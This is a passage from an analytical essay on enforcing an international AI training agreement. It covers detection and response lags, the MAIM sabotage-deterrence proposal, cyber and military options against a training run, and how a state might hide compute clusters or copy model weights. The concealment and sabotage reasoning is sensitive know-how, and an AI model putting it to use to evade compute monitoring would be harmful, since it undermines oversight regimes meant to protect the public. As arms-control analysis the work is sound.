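Natanz shows how long it can take to decide whether a suspicious building is illegal. An AI agreement that banned unmonitored chips would shorten this step as well as the discovery lag, because a photograph of the racks could establish a violation. If the agreement banned only training, the same photograph would leave other governments in Bush's position in June 2007, sure of what the building was but not what it was for.

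Governments can also decide in advance who will judge the evidence. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system that gives states the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The IAEA had no such powers in 2002, and Iran could refuse or delay access for months without breaking off cooperation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to skip most of these steps. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this response, none should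 make such a bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the major powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance. They describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and covert interference in training, continues with open cyberattacks on targets such as a data center's power supply, and ends with physical attacks. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that states communicate these steps in advance, build data centers far from cities and make their AI projects more transparent to each other.

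The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state instead has to act before the dangerous event, based on what its spies report about a rival's computers. In the earlier notation, MAIM works only if $D + R$ is less than $P + T$, so it assumes that discovery comes in time.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of superintelligence, have criticized that assumption and others. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the nuclear analogy and stress the danger that preventive attacks between major powers would escalate. Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), accepts the aim of deterrence but argues that the proposal doesn't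 yet meet the conditions for it. A state must know which act will provoke sabotage, and its rivals must be able to see that act early enough to respond. A "bid for dominance" is too vague. Using AI systems to improve their own successors is a more specific trigger, but this work happens inside a company's computers and could move quickly once it began.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has never required perfect clarity or information. Nuclear powers have long left some of their red lines vague, and a state that isn't sure where a line is may stay further away from it. Hendrycks and Khoja also think intelligence agencies can learn a great deal about leading AI projects by recruiting staff and breaking into their networks. They argue that the critics need to offer something better, because without deterrence, rivals would still have strong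 reasons to race and to attack each other.

Their point about espionage is most convincing for today's AI companies, which employ thousands of people and use ordinary office software. It is weaker for the kind of state that matters for the detection window, one that has signed an agreement, expects to be watched and keeps its project small and isolated.

Vagueness may make a cautious state hold back, but it also slows the response, a problem their reply does not remove. A government that wants to act has to convince itself and others that the rival has crossed the line. The Syrian reactor was a much clearer case than a "destabilizing" AI project, and the United States still spent two months on the evidence and then decided not to attack.

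The Syrian case supports MAIM in one respect. Israel carried out a limited, unacknowledged attack on a single site, and Syria pretended that nothing important had happened. Covert sabotage of a training run would also let both sides avoid acknowledging an attack, since the owner could blame a software fault. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons, so its restraint isn't good evidence of how China or the United States would behave.

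### What the draft agreement provides

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets numerical limits on chips and training, which are meant to avoid vague red lines. Under the draft, a party that suspects a violation can raise its concern with the agreement's technical body, which combines information from inspections and national intelligence. The body can ask for an explanation and carry out a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a place the suspected party has not declared.

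If this fails to settle the matter, the parties can impose trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and can appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a party may take what the draft calls "protective actions", which are cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. It may do so when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The actions must be proportionate and limited to preventing that development, and the other parties promise not to treat them as provocations.

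The draft expects milder measures to come first but lets parties skip them in an emergency. This exception matters for $R$ because if every government had to try sanctions first, a cheater could calculate how much time that gave it, and the experience with Natanz suggests it would be plenty.

Because the parties would have agreed to protective actions in advance, a government would have less persuading to do after a discovery. It would still have to decide for itself whether the evidence was credible and whether the cheater would keep its promise not to retaliate. A state that had just broken the agreement's central rule would be unlikely to keep that promise.

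The draft gives much less detail about violations by companies and individuals. Scher notes that it requires each party to prevent prohibited research within its borders but does not specify the penalties, which could plausibly include prison. Domestic enforcement could work quickly against a company acting alone, since a government can send the police, but it does not help if the government is running the project.

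### Which responses can stop a run in progress

Suppose other governments become confident that a state is training a forbidden model on 100,000 H100s, and the run will take 145 days. The table compares their options. The times are rough judgments based on the cases above and on how training works.

| Response | Time before it begins | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chip supplies | Days, if the supplying countries agree | Very little |
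| Economic sanctions | Days for one country, months or years for a coalition | None directly |
| Cyber operation | Hours if agents already have access, otherwise months or more | Can interrupt or corrupt it |
| Air or missile strike | Hours after the decision, plus weeks or months of preparation | Destroys the chips |

#### Supplies and money

Cutting off the supply of chips is a good response during the preparation stage, when the state is still filling its building. Once the cluster is complete, a cutoff mainly prevents the state from replacing chips that fail. An agreement could change this by requiring chips that stop working unless inspectors keep renewing a license, but the chips now in use don't have this feature.

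Sanctions work by changing a government's mind, and a government that expects to finish in a few months can wait them out. Threatening sanctions may achieve more than imposing them. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. But North Korea still needed years to build a usable arsenal then, so the pressure had time to work.

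#### Cyber operations

The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel and date the start of the effort to about 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran replaced them within months. The attackers took years to design the worm and get it into a plant with no internet connection, so a government could not count on improvising something similar during a 145-day run.

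Training is also resistant to simple interruptions, because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights. If an attacker shuts the cluster down for a week and the last copy is an hour old, the state loses a week and an hour. To delay the run by six months, the attacker would need about 26 such shutdowns.

Quietly corrupting the computation does more harm. If the developer notices the corruption only after 30 days, it has to go back to the last copy it trusts and may lose the whole month. It also has to find the cause. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the cluster's software, and the corruption has to be small enough for engineers to mistake it for ordinary training problems.

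#### Strikes

A strike is the only response in the table that would almost certainly stop a run at that site. Missiles could disable a large data center by hitting its power supply and cooling equipment, or destroy the chips themselves. Under an agreement that controls chips, they would be much harder to replace than the power and cooling equipment. Replacing them would take about seven months even at the alleged pace of the Supermicro scheme.

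However, the attackers can't be sure of destroying the model. If the state keeps a copy of the unfinished weights somewhere else, it can resume training where it stopped once it has enough chips. After a strike on day 100, it would then have 45 days of training left. Israel didn't face this problem when it struck Syria's reactor, because a reactor can't be backed up.

There is also no equivalent of the fuel-loading deadline, because bombing a data center does not become more dangerous to the surrounding population once training begins. This removes a reason to hurry, and perhaps an excuse for hesitant ministers to agree to a strike. The deadline is the end of the training run, when the state can copy the finished weights and hide them, and outsiders may not know when that is.

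Even at Israel's pace, a government that discovered the 145-day run on its first day would act too late, because Israel took 182 days. A government that had already confirmed the evidence could act in time if it needed only the 54 days that Israel took between Bush's refusal and the cabinet's vote. Governments that want to respond during a run would therefore have to finish most of the confirming and persuading before it starts, or agree in advance on what to do.

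### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The United States and China are the most likely parties to an AI agreement and also the states best able to break it. Both have nuclear weapons, and their Security Council vetoes rule out the kind of UN sanctions that Iran faced. Other countries could still impose their own sanctions, but either power could retaliate in kind. China could restrict the rare earths and other critical minerals that the United States depends on, and the United States could restrict the chips that China wants.

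It is much harder to credibly threaten a strike on a nuclear power. Olmert's advisers worried about Syrian missiles and a war with Hezbollah. An American president who considered bombing a data center in China would have to worry about nuclear war, and that China might mistake the strike for the start of a larger attack. Chinese leaders would have the same worries about bombing a data center in the United States. A government might accept that risk if convinced that the project threatened its survival, but it would want far better evidence than Bush had in 2007, and collecting that evidence takes time. The target's nuclear arsenal therefore makes $R$ longer, even if an attack remains possible.

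Cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips in transit are more plausible against such a state, because they can be limited and denied. The injured country is also likely to respond by leaving the agreement and resuming its own AI development, which requires neither access to the violator's territory nor a coalition. But this is what Iklé called a restorative measure, which he said the cheater sees as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With AI, the cheater may come out ahead, because it kept training while the others honored the agreement.

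Iklé proposed that the injured country show in advance that it would do more than restore its position, by spending much more on defense and accepting a faster military competition. For AI, this would mean keeping chips and staff ready to overtake a cheater. This reserve would speed up the response, but the other side would see it as preparation for a breakout.

### The channel between the United States and China

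The United States and China have agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced it after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls super intelligence, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

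According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10 that the AI dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. The channel is therefore meant for accidents that both governments want to contain.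 Neither has agreed to limit training, so there are no violations for the channel to handle yet.

The arms control talks of 1972 produced a permanent Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise questions about compliance. If governments agreed on limits to AI training, a similar body could save weeks when a suspicion has an innocent explanation. A government that saw an unexplained building with a large cooling system could ask about it and request a visit, instead of spending months testing hypotheses as the CIA did, and it would learn something even if the request were refused.

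Asking about a suspected violation warns the violator if the suspicion is correct. Israel rejected diplomacy in 2007 partly because asking would have shown Syria that it had been caught. A state training a model in secret could use the warning to copy the model's weights and move them. A government confident of a violation might therefore avoid the channel until it is ready to act, and then use it mainly to say that its attack is limited to one building.

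## Could a covert run finish first?

The argument that a state could train a forbidden model before anyone stopped it has six premises:

1. A training run takes months.
2. Preparation adds little time in which outsiders could notice anything.
3. Discovery takes years.
4. Consequences take months or years more.
5. A state can hide a cluster large enough to matter.
6. Once the state has the finished weights, consequences are useless.

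The premises about time amount to the timing condition, $P + T < D + R$. The other two premises are the reasons a state would gain anything by meeting that condition.

Each premise of the argument that a covert run could finish first is true of some projects, but few projects satisfy them all. A cluster small enough to hide easily would take years to train a frontier model. Using a large cluster makes training quick, but the cluster takes longer to prepare and is easier to detect. The argument works best for a state that hid around 100,000 chips before the agreement began.

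### Months of work against years of searching

A covert training run could finish before detection on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could repeat Grok 4's run in 145 days, but not on one of 10,000, which would need four years. A state that had stolen frontier weights might need only days or weeks.

Preparation adds almost no time if the state hid its chips before the agreement. A state that starts acquiring chips afterwards would need about 9 months in total at the pace of Colossus 1, or 21 months at the pace of Abilene.

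The opening inventory therefore matters a great deal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the parties locate and start tracking a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins, which would leave an evader few chips to hide. The percentage would have to be very large because even the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China would be enough for a frontier run.

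Those who think discovery takes years can point to nine secret weapons programs. On the most natural reading of the dates, foreigners did not identify any of them with confidence in less than two years. They can add that no inspectorate yet exists to look for data centers, which leave no radioactive particles.

Inspections intrusive enough to find a hidden cluster may also be hard to negotiate. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency states need to judge whether an adversary is complying can also expose other secrets. An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival's inspectors into every large building it owns.

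However, most of the nine programs faced weak inspections or none. Baker found no known major failures in verification of the American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties or in the monitoring system for nuclear tests. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, and detected them all. Missiles and nuclear explosions are conspicuous, so this record is more relevant to a site drawing 130 megawatts than to one drawing 1 megawatt. The record also can't include violations that nobody has discovered.

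The claim about consequences is probably the strongest of the four. Even Israel's response to Syria's reactor, the fastest of the three nuclear cases, took longer than a 145-day training run.

### A simple model of discovery

Suppose other governments have the same chance of discovering a secret project every month, and that discovery takes an average time $\bar D$. The chance that the project is still secret after a time $t$ is then $e^{-t/\bar D}$.

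To stop the project, other governments have to discover it at least $R$ before it finishes. They therefore have a period of $P + T - R$ in which discovery would be useful, and the chance that they stop it is

$$1 - e^{-(P+T-R)/\bar D}.$$

If $P + T$ is no longer than $R$, the chance is zero.

If other governments take four years on average to discover a covert project and another year to respond, they never stop a 6-month project in time, and they stop a 30-month project in 31% of cases. If the average discovery time falls to one year, they stop the longer project in 78% of cases but still never stop the shorter one. The table also includes a faster response and the two totals for a project with 100,000 chips.

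| Preparation plus training | Discovery 4 years, response 1 year | Discovery 4 years, response 1 month | Discovery 1 year, response 1 year | Discovery 1 year, response 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| 9 months | 0% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| 21 months | 17% | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| 30 months | 31% | 45% | 78% | 91% |

Faster detection doesn't help against the nine-month project if governments still need a year to respond, and a faster response helps only a little if detection still takes four years. For the 21-month project, faster detection raises the chance of stopping it before it finishes from 17% to 53%, while a faster response raises it to 34%.

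Governments that could respond within a month would need to discover covert projects in about three and a half months on average to have a 90% chance of stopping the nine-month project. Discovery took much longer than that in every historical case.

The four-year assumption is optimistic about detection compared with the nuclear and biological record. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, a median lag of six years implies a mean of 8.7 years, because a few programs stay hidden for a very long time. With that mean, and if other governments took a year to respond, they would stop the 30-month project in only 16% of cases.

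A modest chance of being stopped might still deter some states. Under the earlier condition for cheating to be worthwhile, a 31% chance of losing the gain deters a state only if the additional penalty is more than 2.2 times the gain. With a 78% chance, a penalty of 0.3 times the gain is enough.

### What the model ignores

The chance of discovery probably varies during a project. It may be highest while the state is diverting chips and clearing land, when discovery also leaves the most time to respond. In the 21-month example with a four-year mean lag, other governments discover the project before it finishes in 35% of cases, but about half of those discoveries come too late for a one-year response. If the same total chance of discovery fell entirely within the first nine months, they would stop the project in the full 35% of cases.

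A state can also choose how to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator picks the route where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would find diverted chips within a year but take ten years to find chips hidden before the agreement, a mean of five or six years would be badly misleading. Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as when the weakest route costs too much or a state combines small violations on several routes.

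The model also assumes that governments always act on a confident discovery and always succeed. If they acted successfully only half the time, every percentage in the table would halve. On the other hand, the model leaves out any delay that governments cause to a project they fail to stop.

Allison and Herzog use a different model for secret nuclear programs. If $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which states attempt them and $q(t)$ is the chance of detecting an attempt, the risk over a planning period $H$ is

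$$\int_0^H \lambda(t)\,[1 - q(t)]\,dt.$$

With one attempt every ten years and a 90% chance of detecting each, the expected number of undetected attempts over 30 years is 0.3. Allison and Herzog call this number a probability, but it can exceed one if attempts are frequent. In their model, the chance of detection, $q$, rises with an index of how far detection technology is ahead of concealment.

This model helps estimate how often secret programs will escape discovery altogether, but not whether governments will discover the others in time, because it counts an attempt as detected even if discovery comes the day before the bomb is ready. Allison and Herzog also set one of its parameters to match the IAEA's 90% target for detecting significant diversions of material. Inspectors try to meet that target by measuring material they know about, so the target is an unreliable basis for estimating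 the chance of finding an undeclared plant.

### Trading size for time

The simple model gives every project the same chance of discovery per month, whatever its size. In practice, a state can make a project harder to detect by using fewer chips, but training then takes longer and the project must stay hidden for longer. The next table shows this tradeoff for a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, at 40% utilization.

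The preparation times are based on xAI's pace at its two Memphis sites. They are probably too long for 10,000 chips, since a converted factory might already have enough power, and too short for 500,000. The last column gives the mean discovery lag at which other governments would have an even chance of stopping the project if they needed six months to respond.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Preparation | Training | Total | Mean discovery lag for an even chance |
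|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 4 months | 4 years | 4.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 50,000 | 65 MW | 4 months | 10 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 8 months or more | 1 month | 9 months or more | About 4 months |

A state that began preparing after the agreement would gain little by using 500,000 chips instead of 100,000. It would save about four months of training but probably lose as much in extra preparation, and its site would be much more conspicuous.

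The choice between 10,000 and 100,000 chips is less clear. Other governments have about 15 times as long to discover the smaller cluster, so the state should prefer it only if it would stay hidden more than 15 times as long as the larger one, and nobody knows whether it would.

A four-year run also has practical disadvantages. Chips would fail, and the state would struggle to replace them under an agreement that tracked new ones. Its engineers would have to either keep the training recipe they chose at the start or restart and lose their work. A state in a hurry would have another reason to choose the larger cluster.

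If the chips were in place before the agreement began, no preparation remains, and training takes five months with 100,000 chips or one month with 500,000. Both are shorter than the six-month response lag, so other governments could not stop either run in time, however quickly they discovered it. They would have to find the chips before the run began, for instance by checking declarations against sales records.

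A state could try to keep the speed of a large cluster while avoiding detection by spreading the chips over many small sites. Each building would be inconspicuous, but many more people would know something about the operation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s together without monitoring, so 100,000 H100s would fill 6,250 such groups. MIRI expects an illicit distributed operation to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each to set it up and maintain it. The state couldn't be sure that no technician would report the network or that foreign intelligence would miss every site.

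### Is a hidden cluster large enough to matter?

A hidden cluster can matter because it breaks the agreement or because it gives its owner an important advantage. Whether it breaks the agreement depends on the limit the agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a strict limit on training computation, ranging from $10^{24}$ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues to $10^{27}$ in two others. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to pass the highest.

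The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the advantage. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 9, 2026) presents Plan A, the group's recommendation for how the United States and China could delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Neither government trusts the other in the scenario, so the group had to consider what a covert project could achieve.

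They estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval), assuming both governments act competently. Their median estimate for the size of the hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that the United States discovers it later.

Other accounts of the analysis give different shares. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, or about 0.25%. Astral Codex Ten gives 1.5%, slightly above the top of the interval, but describes it once as a share of all existing chips and once as a share of China's, which would be far fewer chips. The next table uses a world total of 200 million for every estimate and shows how long each cluster would take to repeat Grok 4's training run at 40% utilization.

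| Estimate | Share of the world total | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 10 weeks |
| Hidden project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 4 weeks |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 10 days |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 5 days |
| Astral Codex Ten, as a share of all chips | 1.5% | 3 million | 5 days |

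On any of these estimates, the covert developer could finish a run as large as Grok 4's long before anyone was likely to stop it. But Astral Codex Ten reports the project's conclusion that such a developer would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Both can be true because one training run is only a small part of reaching and passing the frontier. Researchers also need computing power to try out ideas, and the AI Futures Project treats this as a main driver of progress. In the branch with 500,000 hidden chips, about half of the world's 200 million chips go to AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the legitimate effort's computing power, so it needs a year to do the computation that legitimate researchers do in less than two days.

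Under these assumptions, the timing condition should be applied to the decade it takes to gain a decisive lead rather than the month it takes to finish a training run. With a mean discovery lag of four years and a response lag of one year, other governments have an 89% chance of stopping the project within that decade. If the mean discovery lag is 8.7 years, as in the historical record, the chance is still 65%. The state would finish a forbidden run before other governments could respond, but they would probably stop the project before it produced the decisive lead the state wants.

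The estimate of a decade deserves considerable caution. The day after *Plan A* came out, co-author Thomas Larsen listed covert projects among the topics for further research in a follow-up.

It also depends on Plan A letting the declared data centers keep growing, which makes a hidden cluster a shrinking share of the total. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead halt the training of large new models. If everyone else stopped at $10^{24}$ operations, a hidden cluster that reached $5 \times 10^{26}$ would have used 500 times as many, and its owner could move ahead even with slow progress.

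A large declared stock of chips creates its own danger. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has criticized Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn those chips to the research the agreement had prevented if it collapsed. A state that had secretly developed a better model could also run it on its declared data centers once it decided to break the agreement openly, so it would need the hidden cluster only for training.

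### What could shorten the decade

#### Leaking algorithms

Even if a covert project is short of chips, it can use other researchers' ideas by reading what they publish and having spies copy the rest. This would take little effort under Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project proposes making all AI research public so that companies around the world can catch up with the frontier.

The project's researchers would slow the development of new algorithms and get most of the permitted progress from more chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. This helps only if a covert team can't discover the forbidden algorithms itself. With little computing power for experiments, the team would discover them slowly, but a single lucky idea might be enough.

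One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that unrestricted research would probably produce an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication, and wanted the United States and China to place officials and researchers in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could run it in secret on hardware too small for the other to find.

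Governments could try to restrict the research itself. Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify such restrictions, grouped by whether they target covert projects, declared organizations, declared chips or the general spread of dangerous knowledge. An agreement to restrict research would be much more intrusive than one that only counts chips, and inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

#### A late start

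The timing of the agreement also matters. Plan A begins about a year before AI systems can automate the coding work in AI research. The project's researchers think the prospects are good with that start and better with an earlier one. They think covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement comes after AI can automate that work.

A state that starts a covert project today has to recruit capable researchers and keep them quiet. If AI systems could do most of the research, the state could copy their weights before the agreement took effect and run them on its hidden chips. The project could then do skilled research from the first day, with few people who could defect.

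The project would still be short of computing power, because the automated researchers and their experiments would share the same chips. But those researchers might find ways to use the chips more efficiently, so a project that started late could take much less than a decade. How much less depends on whether AI research is limited mainly by ideas or by experiments, and specialists disagree about that.

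#### Less computation for the same ability

Even without a breakthrough, developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. Epoch estimates that efficiency currently triples each year, while Rahman assumes it would grow by 50% a year under the draft agreement. Over three years, efficiency would increase 27-fold at Epoch's rate and about 3.4-fold at Rahman's.

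Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s and wants a model as capable as one that would need $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the start of the agreement. The table shows how long the training run would take if the state started it later.

| Start of the run | Efficiency grows 50% a year | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| When the agreement begins | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 years later | 21 months | 5 months |
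| 4 years later | 9 months | 18 days |
| 6 years later | 4 months | 2 days |

Waiting therefore gives a state with hidden chips a shorter run, which leaves fewer months for anyone to notice it. Chips that are switched off use no power and give off no heat, so a warehouse full of them is also harder to find than a working cluster. But while the state waits, someone could still find the warehouse, the chips could fail, or the model could stop being worth having. The model would keep its value if the world had stopped training large models, but under Plan A everyone else might have something better by then.

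A fixed limit on training computation also becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grew 50% a year, then after four years $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what $5 \times 10^{24}$ achieve at the start, about the amount OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. If efficiency tripled every year, they would achieve as much as $8 \times 10^{25}$, nearly four times the computation used to train GPT-4. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover models with the same abilities.

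Enforcement becomes even harder as chips improve and training methods need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a given amount of computation then fits into smaller facilities, spreads more easily over several sites and may eventually run on consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It proposes using the time gained from an agreement within a decade or two, before hardware reaches that point.

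These rates may not apply equally to small clusters. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps mainly developers with a lot of computing power. If that's right, a project with 10,000 old chips would gain less than the table implies, and limits on chips would remain effective for longer. The reader offered no evidence for the figure, but how long an agreement could last depends heavily on how much of this progress requires scale.

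### Is a response after completion useless?

A covert training run would probably be hard to reverse once it finished. A state could copy the weights to a dozen hidden locations that same day, and a strike on the data center would then destroy only the chips. If someone later found and destroyed most of the copies, the state could make more from any that remained, which it could not do with warheads.

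The stakes may also be higher than in nuclear arms control. According to War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. An AI race could give the winner a lasting monopoly, in which case neither side would have the same reason for restraint. If a finished model could secure that monopoly within weeks, a response months later would come too late to prevent it.

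A model's weights are useful only when run on chips. At two bytes per weight, one copy of xAI's V9 model needs 3 terabytes of chip memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the copy would need at least 38 of them, more than twice the number that the draft agreement allows outside a monitored facility. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce this to about ten chips, probably with some loss of quality. A state could easily hide the chips for a few copies in a basement, but it would need many more to run an automated research staff or use the model across its economy.

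Much of the possible gain also requires physical industry. To turn a better model into military power, a state would have to build factories, robots or drones, which other governments could see and respond to. Destroying the chips would also prevent the state from using the model to train a better one. The AI Futures Project builds on this in Plan A, in which the parties deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Under that regime, a state could still finish a secret model, but if it revealed the model, it might lose the data centers it needed to use it widely.

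The earlier condition for cheating, with gain $G$, chance of detection $q$ and additional penalty $L$, can include this. If $f$ is the share of the gain that a late response can still take away, cheating pays if

$$(1 - qf)\,G > qL.$$

Suppose the chance of detection is 80% and three-quarters of the gain depends on chips and factories that others can reach. To deter a violation, the penalty then has to exceed half the gain if the response is late, a quarter of the gain if it is prompt, and 1.25 times the gain if it recovers nothing. A late response is therefore worth much less than a prompt one, but it could still deter some violations if governments prepared it in advance.

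The value of $f$ depends on what the model can do with little hardware. A few copies might be enough to find weaknesses in a rival's computer systems or help a small team design a biological weapon, and no strike on a large data center would prevent that. A late response is more useful against a state that wants an economic or military lead, because that state has to use the model on a large scale.

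#### The comparison with a first bomb

A state's first nuclear weapon also helps to protect the program that produced it. After North Korea's first test, any government considering an attack had to allow for the possibility of nuclear retaliation.

After its first bomb, a state needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for each additional one, so sanctions, sabotage and strikes on enrichment plants can still limit the size of its arsenal. An AI model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, but the chips that run them are scarce. After a covert training run, other governments would therefore have to control the chips, much as they try to control bomb material after a first test.

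The 2025 attacks on Iran are a partial precedent for striking AI chips after a covert training run has finished. The attacks apparently left Iran's highly enriched uranium intact, but the loss of centrifuges lengthened US estimates of how long Iran would need for a bomb. Destroying chips might similarly delay a state's use of a trained model, even if the weights survived. The delay would be shorter if the state had more chips elsewhere, or if a few were enough for its purpose.

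A state can also dismantle its nuclear bombs after building them, as South Africa did. It could delete a forbidden AI model too, but inspectors could not confirm that it had deleted every copy. Other governments could be more confident if it surrendered the chips.

Finishing a covert training run would also change less for the United States or China than building a nuclear weapon did for North Korea. Their nuclear arsenals already discourage attacks, so other governments would have much the same options against them before and after the run ended.
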